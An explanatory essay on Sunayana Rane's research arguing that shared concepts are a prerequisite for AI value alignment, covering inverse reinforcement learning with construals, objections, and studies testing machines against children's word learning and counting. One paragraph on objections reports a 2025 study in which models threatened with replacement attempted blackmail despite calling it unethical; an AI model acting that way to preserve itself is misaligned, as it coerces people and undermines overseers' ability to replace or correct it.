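# Sunayana Rane on concept alignment as a prerequisite for value alignment

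## What is concept alignment, and why does Sunayana Rane put it before value alignment?

Sunayana Rane is a computer scientist at Princeton University who argues that AI systems must share the concepts people use to understand the world before anyone can align them with human values. If someone tells a system to protect pedestrians but its concept of a pedestrian differs from theirs, it will not reliably protect the people they had in mind.

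Tom Griffiths co-authored many of Rane's papers. He directs Princeton's Computational Cognitive Science Lab, which studies the mathematical foundations of human cognition. Rane's earliest entry in the bibliographic index RankDBLP is a 2022 preprint on machines and children's word learning, which appeared in 2023 at CogSci, the annual conference of the Cognitive Science Society. Two later papers argue that concept alignment is a prerequisite for value alignment. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Ho and colleagues, 2024) states the thesis mathematically and tests it on human participants. It came out as a preprint in 2023 and as a conference paper in July 2024. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) makes the general, philosophical case. Rane and colleagues first presented it as a poster at a 2023 workshop on AI and moral philosophy, then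 posted it online in January 2024.

A 2024 study examined whether image-generating models can count. ML Anthology, another index, lists nine publications by Rane for 2024 and 2025, including work on describing images and on evaluating language models with methods from animal cognition research. Rane also turned toward law in those years. *Position: The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) proposed holding AI systems to the legal test of what a reasonable person would do, and listed the University of Chicago Law School as Rane's second affiliation. *Position: AI's growing due process problem* (Rane, 2025) argued that current AI systems cannot guarantee people's right to understand and contest certain official decisions. The latest paper, *The Foreseeability Paradox* (Rane, 2026), concerns who should answer for AI harms that ordinary people cannot foresee. Rane presented it in July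 2026 at a conference in Fontainebleau, France, whose programme lists Princeton as Rane's affiliation.

Value alignment means making an AI system act in accordance with what people value. Concept alignment means bringing the concepts it uses to understand a situation into line with the ones people use. Suppose someone asks a household robot to throw out the food that has gone bad. A value-aligned robot would act on the person's wish to avoid both poisoning anyone and wasting good food. But it also needs concept alignment, so that it counts the same food as "gone bad" as the person does. If it judges only by the printed date, it will throw out good cheese that is past its date and keep a mouldy loaf that isn't. Changing how heavily it weighs waste against poisoning won't correct its idea of which food has gone bad.

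### The argument of "Concept Alignment"

Rane and colleagues argue that value alignment, as people usually define it, is too vague to work on. Nobody has settled whose values an AI system should follow, how those values change with context, or whether the system understands what it means for a person to value something. Humans disagree about values too, often violently, but they have elections, courts and other institutions for dealing with those disagreements, however imperfectly. Rane and colleagues think this process depends on people already having a great deal in common in how they conceive of the world, though this usually goes unnoticed. Two neighbours who quarrel over a fence at least agree on what a fence is, but nobody can assume that a machine shares even that concept.

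Rane and colleagues use the history of science to show what happens without concept alignment. Followers of Aristotle and Newton both use the word "motion", but Aristotelian physics aims to explain changes of quality, including a leaf turning brown, while Newtonian physics aims to explain how projectiles move. Philosophers of science call such frameworks incommensurable because they divide up the world so differently that neither side can assess the other's claims by its own standards. Rane and colleagues add that two such physicists would struggle to agree on values for their science, such as which questions deserve study. A word can also stay in use after the concept behind it has changed. "Atom" comes from the Greek for "indivisible", and physicists kept the word after they had split atoms.

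The example of the two physicists supports a weaker claim than the one Rane and colleagues draw from it. They write that the two could not hold a productive dialogue, but Galileo learned Aristotle's physics as a student and spent much of his career arguing against it in terms that Aristotelians understood. Different concepts make agreement harder and slower but not impossible, and people can learn a foreign framework without giving up their own.

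Their second human example is clearer. A young child watches someone pour the same amount of liquid into two glasses, one short and wide, the other tall and thin, and still believes that the tall glass holds more. Adults know better because they have a concept of volume that the child still lacks. Rane and colleagues remark that the child and an adult might find it hard to agree on a fair allocation of juice. Even if they share the same values and both sincerely want equal shares, they will disagree about who has been cheated, and moral instruction won't help the child. Their disagreement comes only from the child's missing concept, as the thesis requires.

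For machines, Rane and colleagues offer three cases: Facebook software that labelled Black men as primates, an Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian because its software lacked a concept of someone crossing the road away from a crosswalk, and an image classifier that had learned to use "wolf" for snow in the background. The Uber case is the most telling, because the failure was fatal and a human driver's concept of a pedestrian would have included the person crossing. The wolf case is weaker evidence, because Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who reported it in 2016, built the classifier to fail by choosing training photographs in which the wolves stood in snow. It shows that a classifier can learn to use a label for something other than the concept it names, but not how often this happens by accident. All three cases also involve software for recognising images or objects on the road.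 Fluent language models need a separate argument, because they use words like "wolf" and "pedestrian" much as people do.

Rane and colleagues take that argument from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A linguist is working out an unknown language when a native speaker points toward a rabbit in the grass and says "gavagai". The obvious translation is "rabbit", but the word might also mean a temporal stage of a rabbit or an undetached rabbit part, because whenever one of these is present, so are the others. Quine concluded that no evidence from the speaker's behaviour could single out one translation. Rane and colleagues apply this to chatbots: a system may use "rabbit" correctly in every conversation anyone has had with it and still attach a different meaning to the word. They therefore argue that only a shared conceptual structure, not skilled use of language, should persuade us that a machine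 understands what we understand.

But Quine's argument applies equally to people, since nobody can directly observe what a neighbour means by "rabbit" either. Quine concluded that there is no further fact about what the word refers to, whereas Rane and colleagues treat the shared structure as something real that researchers can find and measure. They argue that humans have independent grounds for trusting one another. People have similar bodies, childhoods and surroundings, so a human who says "rabbit" very probably means what other humans mean. An AI system offers no such grounds, so the standard of proof for it should be higher. This position is sensible, but it rests on the claim that minds with different histories are more likely to diverge in untested cases, rather than on Quine's argument. Experiments can provide evidence about that claim.

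### How concepts get their content

If human concepts agree because people have similar histories, then it matters how people acquire concepts. Rane and colleagues draw on the developmental psychologist Susan Carey, whose theory is called Quinian bootstrapping. According to Carey, children first learn many words as placeholders, symbols with little meaning attached, and gradually fill them with meaning, mainly by drawing analogies. Other psychologists agree that children fill in the meaning but dispute how they do it. Rane and colleagues describe words as buckets that fill up with sensations, thoughts, feelings and memories. One person hears "apple" and thinks of a sweet red one, while another thinks of a tart green one. The contents of their buckets differ slightly, but they still understand each other because they have had similar experience with real apples. Shared experience leaves much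 more room for disagreement about "love" or "democracy", but it gives people enough common language to discuss where they differ.

Machines might learn concepts in a similar way. Imagen, a Google model that generates pictures from text, starts from a language model trained only on text and then learns to connect its representations of words with visual information. PaLM-E, a robotics model, also starts from a language model and adds data from the robot's sensors. Rane and colleagues compare this to the child's placeholders, though a machine's words already carry a good deal of content from text before any images are added. They count such systems as a first step. If a model can draw an apple, people can check the drawing to see something of what the model connects with the word.

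This account also suggests a way to set standards for machines. Rane and colleagues give an invented example in which studies of child development find that children recognise an apple by sight within 18 months, know how one feels and tastes within three years, and use the word reliably within five. With real figures, researchers could list what people can reasonably assume others know about apples, then test a machine against that list. Rane's studies of word learning and counting apply this approach.

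People continue to adjust their concepts after early learning, including as they talk. If one speaker explains that the apple is green, the other easily adjusts. Psychologists have measured this mutual adjustment in several ways. One measure, complexity matching, tracks how closely two people's patterns of activity correspond over time as they interact. Abney and colleagues (2014), whose experiment Rane and colleagues cite, found that it rose between partners in a friendly conversation and fell between partners in an argument. Rane and colleagues suggest using such measures on conversations between people and AI systems. The evidence fits their purpose only loosely, since two people can get on well while misunderstanding each other, or argue because each understands what the other means.

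Rane and colleagues aim for communication in natural language with AI systems that is "functionally equivalent" to communication among humans. This requires at least the degree of shared understanding that people usually have with each other, and they leave it to experiments to find out what that degree is. A machine does not need to have the same inner experience of an apple as a person, or to match any one person exactly. They also don't want every system to think like a person. AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go with a move that the player said no human would have made. Behavior unlike a human's is welcome when the goal is discovery, but it can kill someone when the system is driving a car on a public road.

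Rane and colleagues think the most widespread alignment method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is incomplete for this goal. People rank examples of a system's behaviour, researchers train a second model to predict the rankings, and the system then learns to produce behaviour that the second model scores highly. Every step deals with behaviour, and Rane and colleagues object that nobody knows how the resulting changes affect the system's concepts, or whether the method encourages human-like concepts at all. They still regard it as an interesting start because it involves people, and they ask for versions that work on concepts directly.

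An experiment with game-playing agents gives the objection some support. *GRAIL* (2026) describes agents that learn through rewards but make decisions using named concepts such as "left of ladder", so researchers can inspect what each concept responds to. In the video game Kangaroo, agents that earned reasonable scores had some concepts systematically wrong. "Left of ladder" activated for a ladder on a different platform. "On ladder" was biased toward the top platform even for ladders lower down, probably because reaching the top brings a disproportionately large reward. Neither error was visible from the score alone. Adding some weak supervision of the concepts to the reward for actions reduced the problem but did not remove it. The analysis covers selected cases from a simple game, which is very different from a language model trained on human rankings, so it shows that rewarding good behaviour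 can leave bad concepts in place but gives little evidence of how common this is.

### Objections to putting concepts first

The idea of making AI systems safer by working on their concepts is older than Rane's papers. In 2015 the researcher Kaj Sotala published a series of posts called "Concept Safety" on the forum LessWrong, exploring how to build AI systems whose concepts resemble those of humans. Rane makes the stronger claim that concepts come before values, and much of the disagreement is about that order.

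Some concepts seem to rule that order out. Calling an act cruel describes it as the deliberate infliction of suffering and also condemns it. Philosophers, following Bernard Williams, call such concepts "thick". Cruel acts have little in common apart from what people find wrong with them. They can include a remark that causes no physical pain, while a dentist may hurt a patient on purpose without being cruel. Someone with no sense of what is wrong with cruelty would therefore have trouble telling which new cases are cruel. If so, a machine cannot learn the concept first and the value afterwards.

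The best answer to the thick-concept objection is that understanding a value is different from holding it. A historian can learn to apply "blasphemy" exactly as a medieval bishop would have, without thinking blasphemy is wrong. A machine might master "cruel" in the same way, by learning what people condemn and why. But the machine then has to learn about human values to get the concept right, so the objection partly stands. *Alignment Games* (2026), a framework for repairing misunderstandings between people and AI systems, also ties concepts to values. It counts a difference in the priorities that collaborators attach to the same word as a conceptual misalignment. The Kangaroo agents are another example, because their concept of being on a ladder was skewed toward the location of the reward. Learning concepts strictly before values therefore looks untenable for "cruelty", "fairness" or "dignity",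 though it remains plausible for simpler concepts such as "pedestrian" or "volume". Despite the word "prerequisite" in the paper's title, Rane's own formal model has an observer infer a person's concepts and wants together, so the objection doesn't apply to that version.

Another doubt is that concept alignment may not need any special effort. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has conjectured that the world contains natural abstractions, summaries of its structure so useful that most capable learners will converge on them. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a similar idea for neural networks, the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models' internal representations become more alike as the models grow more capable, even when some are trained on images and others on text. If both ideas are right, a large model trained on human writing will learn most human concepts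 from that training alone.

This would not refute Rane, because a prerequisite that is easy to meet is still a prerequisite. The objection concerns how much work remains, and Rane and colleagues partly answer it by noting that matching representations offer clues but do not guarantee that a model uses human concepts in a human way. Agreement between two models is also different from agreement between a model and a person. And a system whose concepts are broadly similar to ours can still fail in unusual cases, as the Uber car did, even though its software presumably recognised pedestrians well enough at crosswalks. Still, the objection weakens the paper's most sweeping remark, that the concepts of AI systems are "often so grossly misaligned" with ours. Rane and colleagues supported that remark with image classifiers and a car, and it is harder to defend for a language model that can discuss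 jaywalking at length. Rane has since shifted the emphasis. In the 2026 paper, the danger is that AI behaviour departs from human behaviour in ways people do not expect, which is made worse because people tend to attribute a human-like mind to anything that talks like one. On this account, fluency makes the remaining gaps harder to spot, however few they are.

Been Kim, an interpretability researcher and a co-author of Rane's counting study, questions whether machines should do all the adjusting if they have concepts that people would benefit from learning. In the Stanford lecture *Model Interpretability & Editing*, Kim (2023) said, "My dream is to learn something new by communicating with machines". Two years later, Schut, Kim and colleagues reported extracting chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself the game, and using example positions to teach them to four grandmasters,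 who then did better on positions of the same kind. Forcing AlphaZero to use human concepts from the start might have prevented it from developing that knowledge.

Rane and colleagues allow for this in their remarks on AlphaGo, though they do not explain how a system should use its strange concepts in research but not when driving. Kim's lecture also suggests a reply, since Kim notes that a conversation with a machine assumes some common vocabulary. People need to share some concepts with a machine before they can learn new ones from it. The grandmasters could learn from AlphaZero because they and the program already shared the board, the pieces and the aim of the game. Shared concepts are therefore a starting point for Kim's project as well, but Kim's work challenges the assumption that machines should always adapt to fixed human concepts.

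The remaining objection is that, even if Rane is right, concept alignment may not achieve much, because understanding a rule does not make anyone follow it. In the paper on the reasonable person, Rane gives the example of texting while driving, which the average person sometimes does but a reasonable person would not. Drivers who text still understand what pedestrians and risks are. AI systems can fail in the same way. In 2025, Anthropic placed models from several companies in a fictional firm and threatened them with replacement. Some described blackmail as unethical in their written reasoning and then attempted it anyway, so the cause was not a missing concept of blackmail. A system with bad aims might even do more harm the better it understood people, since it could better predict what they would believe.

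Rane and colleagues never claim that shared concepts would be sufficient. They call shared concepts groundwork for aligning values and behaviour, which they treat as separate goals still to be reached. But the objection does limit what their research can achieve. Better concepts would prevent accidents like the one with the Uber car, in which a system had no category for what was in front of it, but they would do little about a system that sees the situation as a person would and still acts badly.

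## How can misreading a person's concepts lead a machine to misread their values?

The philosophical case for concept alignment leaves open how much damage a mismatch in concepts would do. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane and colleagues address this with a mathematical model, a simulation and an experiment on people. All three concern a machine that tries to infer what someone wants from what they do.

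Researchers call this task inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and the system learns by trial and error to get the highest total score it can. That works for chess, where a win can score 1 and a loss −1, but it is hard to write a reward function for scrambling an egg. In IRL, the machine looks for the reward function that best explains examples of human behaviour. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published use of IRL, in which Barnes and colleagues (2024) used data on 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills and scenery. These estimates let them improve the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

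A traveller who never takes a certain shortcut may dislike it, or may not know it exists. Standard IRL excludes the second possibility because it assumes that the person knows the true transition function, T, which gives the probability of each possible next situation after an action. It also assumes that the person uses T to plan and chooses well, apart from some random noise. Rane and colleagues give the example of someone standing in a bike lane while waiting to cross the road. If a machine assumes that this person knows what a bike lane is, it may infer that they want to be hit by a bicycle.

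### Construals

The alternative comes from earlier work by Mark Ho, the second author of Rane's paper. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, proposed that people plan with a construal, a simplified picture of the task that includes only some of its causes and effects. In a living room, one such relation is that pulling the coffee table moves it, and another is that backing into the couch makes you stumble. Someone who leaves the couch out of their construal will plan to pull the table without trouble and then trip in the real room. The theory, called value-guided construal, scores each construal like this:

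value of a construal = how well its plan works in the real task − how many causes and effects it includes

The best construal includes the details that improve the plan and omits the rest. To test this, Ho and colleagues had 161 people steer a dot through twelve mazes and then rate how aware they had been of each obstacle. The theory predicted the ratings. It also predicted which obstacles people would remember in another experiment, where some obstacles were far from the best route but mattered for choosing it.

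Rane and colleagues borrow the idea that people plan with a construed transition function, T̃, while acting in a world that follows T. The theory behind this idea also explains which details people leave out, but the maze experiment makes little use of that explanation. According to the theory, people should notice any detail that is worth the effort, and the only way to reach a favourite bakery surely is. The people in the mazes miss such details. The mazes resemble those in Ho, Cohen and Griffiths's 2023 study of rigidity in people's construals, so the mistake is plausible, but it is a failure to simplify well.

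### Inferring rewards and construals together

The reward-only model, which is standard IRL, applies Bayes' rule to the reward function R:

P(R | path) = P(path | R) × P(R) / P(path)

P(R) is how plausible the rewards seemed before anyone watched the person. P(path | R) is how likely someone with those rewards would be to take the observed path, and the model calculates it by multiplying the probabilities of the individual steps, always using the true T. The joint model treats the construal as a second unknown:

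P(R, T̃ | path) = P(path | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃) / P(path)

It can then add up the probabilities across all construals to find out which rewards are most likely overall.

Rane and colleagues explain the difference with a story about Alice, who wants coffee and strongly prefers a family bakery to a fast food restaurant. In some layouts of the city, she can reach the bakery only by cutting through buildings that she doesn't know are unlocked. Suppose she makes three trips, each in a different layout. She goes to the bakery in the first, where it is on an open street, but gets fast food in the other two, where the bakery is behind the unlocked buildings.

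The following numbers are invented to illustrate the calculation. A person makes the choice that fits their preferences and knowledge with probability 0.9, and every combination of preference and knowledge is equally likely at the start.

| Alice prefers | Does she know the buildings are unlocked? | Expected choices | Probability of her actual choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | Bakery every time | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
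| Bakery | No | Bakery, then fast food twice | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 |
| Fast food | Yes | Fast food every time | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| Fast food | No | Fast food every time | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |

The reward-only model uses only the rows in which Alice knows about the buildings, and gives a 90% probability (0.081 / 0.090) that she prefers fast food. The joint model uses all four rows and gives an 82% probability (0.738 / 0.900) that she prefers the bakery.

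The first trip provides most of the evidence that Alice prefers the bakery. Without it, the joint model's probability for the bakery falls to about 34%, below the initial 50%. A preference for fast food explains the other two trips whether or not Alice knows about the buildings, while a preference for the bakery explains them only if she doesn't. So a machine that allows for a person's ignorance also needs to observe them in situations where that ignorance makes no difference.

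### The simulation and the human study

Rane and colleagues turned the story into mazes on a grid. Each maze has a pink goal, a yellow goal and several three-by-three blue blocks. The blocks are mostly dark blue and impassable, but some contain light blue squares, called notches, that a person can walk through. The simulated walkers either understood notches or treated every block as solid, and they preferred either pink or yellow, which makes four scenarios. Each walker crossed three grids.

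The two models did about equally well when the walker understood notches. They reached different conclusions in the scenario that matches Alice's, where the walker prefers pink but doesn't understand notches, and so reaches pink in only one of the three grids. The joint model correctly inferred a preference for pink, while the reward-only model confidently inferred a preference for yellow. This confirms that the error can occur, though the result was close to guaranteed, because the simulated walkers behaved as the joint model assumes and the researchers had specified for that model which feature a walker might miss.

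They then showed replays of the same paths to 100 people and asked them, true or false, whether each walker realised it could walk through notches and whether it preferred pink to yellow. In the hard scenario, 70% got the preference right, compared with 98 or 99% in the other three. Across scenarios, people's average answers about preferences correlated at 0.970 with the joint model's and 0.757 with the reward-only model's.

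Each of those correlations rests on four data points, and the models differ mostly on one of them, the hard scenario. That scenario therefore provides the main evidence. In it, a clear majority of the 100 participants did better than the reward-only model, well beyond chance, but 30 gave the same wrong answer as the model.

The instructions also helped participants by telling them before the test that notches can be hard to see and that a walker might not be paying attention to them. Participants also read that each person always picks their preferred goal if they think it is accessible, and that a goal may seem inaccessible to someone who overlooks notches. Together, these statements describe nearly all of the joint model. The study shows that most people can apply this explanation once they have it, but it can't show that they would think of it unprompted.

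### How large can the error be?

Rane and colleagues also give a limit on how much worse a machine could do by ignoring construals. Suppose one machine learns a way of acting from the joint model and another from the reward-only model, and both then act in the real task. The difference between their total rewards is at most

γ × |R|max / (1 − γ)² × the largest L1 gap between T and T̃

Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that sets how much future rewards count, and |R|max is the size of the largest single reward or penalty. The L1 gap for an action is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that T and T̃ give to each possible next situation. It is 0 if T and T̃ agree completely and 2 if they have no outcome in common.

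Rane's paper correctly reproduces the formula from *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020), but applies it to a different situation. In the original theorem, an expert demonstrates a task in a world that actually works differently from the learner's, for instance by driving a car with different technical characteristics. Alice instead has a wrong picture of the same city. This difference is harmless when she avoids doors she wrongly thinks are locked, because she would take the same path in a city where they were locked. It matters if she plans to walk through a door that turns out to be locked, because she then ends up somewhere her picture did not predict. The theorem also compares the mismatched learner with one that has no mismatch, so using the joint model as the second learner assumes that it recovers the person's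 rewards correctly.

The limit is also very loose. With γ at 0.9, rewards between −1 and 1, and a gap of 2, it comes to 180. But total reward must then fall between −10 and 10, so the true difference cannot exceed 20. A gap of 2 is normal in a maze. If a step into a notch always succeeds and the walker believes it always fails, a single overlooked notch produces this maximum gap, even in a corner that nobody needs to visit. With a gap of 2 and any γ above 0.5, the limit is larger than the biggest possible difference, so it rules nothing out in these mazes.

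Rane and colleagues call the bound tight and conclude that the risk grows rapidly with the mismatch, the rewards and the discount factor. The upper limit on the loss grows this way, but the loss itself may not. Viano and colleagues support the claim of tightness with a worked example, but the loss in it is γ / (1 − γ) times the mismatch. At γ = 0.9, the loss is nine times the mismatch, while the bound is ninety times the mismatch. The example shows that the loss from ignoring a mismatch can grow with the mismatch, which is more useful for Rane's purposes than the bound.

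### A missing concept or a false belief?

Alice's mistake may be factual rather than conceptual. She presumably knows what an unlocked building is but doesn't realize that these buildings are unlocked. If a passer-by told her the doors were open, she would go straight to the bakery. By contrast, no single fact would correct the child who thinks a tall glass holds more juice.

The mathematics does not separate the two cases, since T̃ represents only what the person expects to happen, not why. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman had already used a similar model for ordinary false beliefs in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015). Their model infers a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together. In one example, very close to the café story, someone goes to a donut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. The model still gives a probability of 0.59 that they prefer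 the café, because it allows for people giving in to temptation when a donut is near. In another example, the person may walk toward a noodle shop without knowing that it has closed. People who judged the same paths also explained them by temptation and false beliefs instead of random error.

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) came even closer to Rane's formalism. They inferred the transition function a person has in mind, such as a mistaken idea of how a spacecraft responds to its controls in the game Lunar Lander. They then used it to infer what the person wants. In simulation, standard IRL failed to learn the rewards of users with such mistaken beliefs, but a version that used the inferred beliefs succeeded.

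Rane's paper cites Evans and colleagues, and its contribution is to connect this kind of inference with construals and value alignment. But its closing examples are mostly about ignorance of facts. A driver who merges into a car in their blind spot has the concept of a car, and a surgeon who leaves an instrument inside a patient knows what an instrument is. The bike lane is a better example, because a visitor from a place without bike lanes might lack the concept.

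There is a more serious gap between the model and the thesis that machines must share people's concepts. In the maze, the machine already has the richer concept. It can represent notches, and its task is to recognise that the walker can't. If it adopted the walker's concepts, it would also treat every block as solid and could never show Alice the way to the bakery. It needs to keep its own concepts while modelling hers. Psychologists would call this theory of mind, which is different from sharing a concept.

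The Uber car had the opposite problem, since it lacked a category that human drivers have. The joint model offers little help there because it considers only simplified versions of a task that the machine already represents in full. Suppose people in Alice's city avoid walking through a churchyard during a funeral, but the machine's map marks places only as open or blocked. None of the construals it considers would include funerals, so it might infer that Alice dislikes the churchyard and route her around it every day.

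This suggests a way to repair the argument. A machine can attribute to people only those construals that it can represent, so it must be able to represent the distinctions people draw, even if it doesn't plan with them itself. The maze experiment assumes this ability by giving the machine a representation of the notch. On this reading, the more modest thesis is that a machine must be able to represent human concepts to interpret human behaviour, but may use better ones for its own decisions.

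### What behaviour cannot settle

Even a machine with the right concepts can't determine people's values just by watching them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split behaviour into a reward function and a planner, the process that turns a person's wants into actions. They proved that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Suppose Alice prefers fast food but always chooses the option she likes less among those she thinks are open to her. She would visit the bakery in the first layout and the fast food restaurant in the other two, as before. Watching more trips wouldn't help, because this contrary Alice and the ordinary one would behave identically in every layout.

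Preferring simpler explanations of people's behaviour is not enough to identify what they want. Reversing both the rewards and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of a description, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that some absurd explanations are simpler than the reasonable one. A machine therefore has to start with assumptions about how people's actions relate to their wants. According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), a method must either assume a model of behaviour or learn one from data.

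The joint model assumes that people pursue what they want fairly competently, given how they construe the situation. The instructions for participants in the human study included the same assumption. Most of us would accept it for someone buying coffee, but it is less safe for a smoker who wants to quit, an example from Evans and colleagues. The smoker's daily behaviour goes against what they value, even though they understand cigarettes perfectly well.

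The joint model's conclusions also depend on its starting probabilities. The café calculation assumed a 50% chance that Alice didn't know about the buildings. If that chance is only 10%, the same three trips lead the joint model to rate the bakery and fast food as equally likely. Someone has to estimate how likely people are to overlook an unlocked door, and a machine with a poor estimate will misread Alice even though it models her construal.

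### Beyond small mazes

Rane and colleagues acknowledge that they knew in advance which features people might overlook and could control them. Real settings have countless features, and the researchers say a simple hard-coded list of construals would clearly not be enough. They planned to develop methods for larger sets of rewards and construals. This may be difficult, because Reddy and colleagues, who learned people's beliefs from tasks with known rewards, noted that the beliefs were usually too hard to learn correctly when the rewards were unknown.

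In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), with Ho as senior author, have since taken part of the problem to a larger scale by inferring what drivers tend to notice or ignore. In a simple driving game, they simulated a driver who tends to ignore ice, then fitted a standard IRL model that could explain the driver's behaviour by adding a reward for driving on ice. The simulated driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, but the fitted model mostly avoided the second patch and sometimes failed to reach the goal. This strengthens Rane's case because it suggests that a model that attributes a strange preference to a person with a limited construal can fail even to predict what that person will do.

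They then moved to ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. They simulated 215 drivers with different habits of attention and reliably recovered those habits from about twelve minutes of driving each. But the drivers were simulated, each kept a single construal throughout a scene, and the researchers already knew the rewards. They leave inferring rewards and attention together to future work and cite Rane's paper as a study of how people do it. The simple game also showed that some dangerous habits are hard to detect. A tendency to ignore parked cars had little visible effect on the simulated drivers' behavior, because the penalty for hitting one was so large that they paid attention to parked cars anyway.

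Asking people may work better than watching them for longer. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) reports almost perfect accuracy in inferring agents' motivations from their behaviour in a navigation task, but less than 50% accuracy for their belief systems. It proposes asking agents to explain their decisions. A belief system is much broader than a belief about a door, so these figures don't apply directly to Alice. But if she says she thought the buildings were locked, the machine no longer has to guess her construal from three trips, although it must assume she is telling the truth.

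## What did Rane find by testing machines against children's word learning and counting?

If a machine must be able to represent the distinctions people draw, researchers need a way to check whether it can. Rane looked for a method in child psychology, which has detailed records of when children learn particular words and numbers. Both of her studies tested systems that are now old, so the scores don't describe current ones, but other researchers have since repeated the counting test on newer machines.

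### Word learning

A child learning the word "cup" has to connect it with something visible, which is easier for some words than others. *Predicting Word Learning in Children from the Performance of Computer Vision Systems* (Rane, Nencheva and colleagues, 2023) used machines to measure this difficulty.

The data on children came from WordBank, a database of parents' reports of the words their children say, and covered 5,520 toddlers learning North American English. The researchers found the age of acquisition for about 1,200 words that toddlers commonly produce between 16 and 30 months. A word's age of acquisition is the age at which at least half of children produce it. They then averaged these ages within 20 categories, including body parts, animals, action words and connecting words such as "because".

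The machines learned from COCO, a collection of photographs with five human-written captions each. The researchers trained them on 113,278 of these pictures. Image classifiers predicted which of 855 words appeared in a picture's captions, while captioning systems wrote a sentence of their own. Each type needed its own score:

- AUC, for classifiers, is the probability that the system rates a word as more likely for a random picture whose captions contain it than for one whose captions don't. Guessing gives 0.5.
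- SPICE, for captioners, splits a caption into small claims, such as "woman sitting" and "sitting on chair", and checks them against the human captions. A word's score is the average over the claims that contain it.

If the same categories are hard for machines and children, machines should score higher on categories that children learn earlier, so machine score and age of acquisition should be negatively correlated.

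| System | Correlation with age of acquisition | Correlation with concreteness |
|---|---|---|
| VGG classifier, pretrained | −0.280 | 0.303 |
| ResNet50 classifier, from scratch | −0.138 | 0.092 |
| ResNet50 classifier, pretrained | −0.531 | 0.459 |
| Captioner: ResNet101 and LSTM | −0.515 | 0.733 |
| Captioner: Faster R-CNN and LSTM | −0.617 | 0.744 |
| Captioner: Faster R-CNN and Transformer | −0.565 | 0.690 |

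All six correlations with age were negative, and the last four were statistically significant. The "pretrained" classifiers had already learned from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. This seems to matter, since the same ResNet50 design showed almost no correlation with age without pretraining.

An older predictor, how often adults say a word to children, had a correlation of −0.377 with age of acquisition, weaker than that of the four successful systems. When Rane and colleagues put word frequency and a machine's score into the same regression, the scores from those four systems still predicted when children learn a category, and frequency no longer added anything reliable. Frequency alone also doesn't explain why quantifiers, such as "more", are hard for both children and machines, since these words are common in both speech to children and COCO's captions.

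The link disappeared when the researchers added concreteness, a rating of how much a word refers to something people can experience with their senses. Concreteness was then the only significant predictor. Frequency and the best captioner's score together explained 43% of the variation between categories, while concreteness and that score explained 65%, with the score contributing almost nothing.

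Rane and colleagues read this as a success. The captioning models' scores correlated with concreteness at about 0.7, so the models were apparently measuring the same thing objectively, from a dataset, without anyone having to judge how abstract a word feels. "Automatically" would be safer than "objectively", because the scores depend on which photographs COCO contains and what the people who captioned them chose to mention, and one classifier's scores had almost no relation to concreteness. Rane and colleagues also suggest that machines could pick up differences that the ratings miss. People may rate "hello" and "economy" as equally abstract, but "hello" often goes with a wave. This possibility is a good reason to continue the work, though averages over 20 categories can't show whether the machines captured such differences.

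A larger problem for concept alignment is that two learners can find the same words easy without meaning the same thing by them. Almost any system that learns from pictures will do better on words for visible things, such as "chair", than on connecting words such as "because". The classifier that used "wolf" for snow would score very well on that word if every wolf in the test photographs stood in snow, and its success would fit with the early age at which children learn animal names. Rane and colleagues suggest that the structure of the learning problem may produce the similarity between machines and children. Their study is therefore better evidence about what makes words hard to learn than about what machines understand by them.

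### Asking an image generator for five lemons

Number allows a stricter test, because an observer can check whether a picture contains exactly five lemons. Psychologists also know a great deal about how children learn what "five" means. Many children can recite to ten long before they know what the words mean, so counting is a favourite example for the theory that words begin as placeholders. Condry and Spelke (2008) found three-year-olds who could recite to ten but could not reliably produce more than two objects. These children didn't see that "eight" was a better label than "four" for a set of eight.

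In the Give-N task, an experimenter asks a child to give a puppet exactly N toys. By age two and a half to three, most children can reliably give one, but hand over an arbitrary handful for any larger number. Psychologists call children at this stage one-knowers. A few months later they become two-knowers, then three-knowers, and in some studies four-knowers. They then grasp that each number in the list means one more than the last, and that the final word of a count gives the size of the set, rather than learning five, six and seven one at a time. *Nothing from Something* (2026), a paper on whether language models can discover zero, calls such children "cardinal-principle-knowers" and infers that they now represent the natural numbers as a system.

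Rane, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *Can Generative Multimodal Models Count to Ten?*, adapted Give-N to Parti, a Google model that generates images from text. They used versions with 350 million, 3 billion and 20 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The prompts combined counts from 1 to 15 with the 20 food words and 20 animal words that children learn most easily according to WordBank. Smaller sets of prompts added adjectives or artistic media to five of these nouns. Human raters counted the objects in each picture. The table gives the correlation between the number requested and the number drawn.

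| Prompt | 350 million | 3 billion | 20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, "five lemons" | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Usual adjective, "three fluffy dogs" | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Odd adjective, "three spiky dogs" | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Artistic medium, "graffiti of two apples" | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

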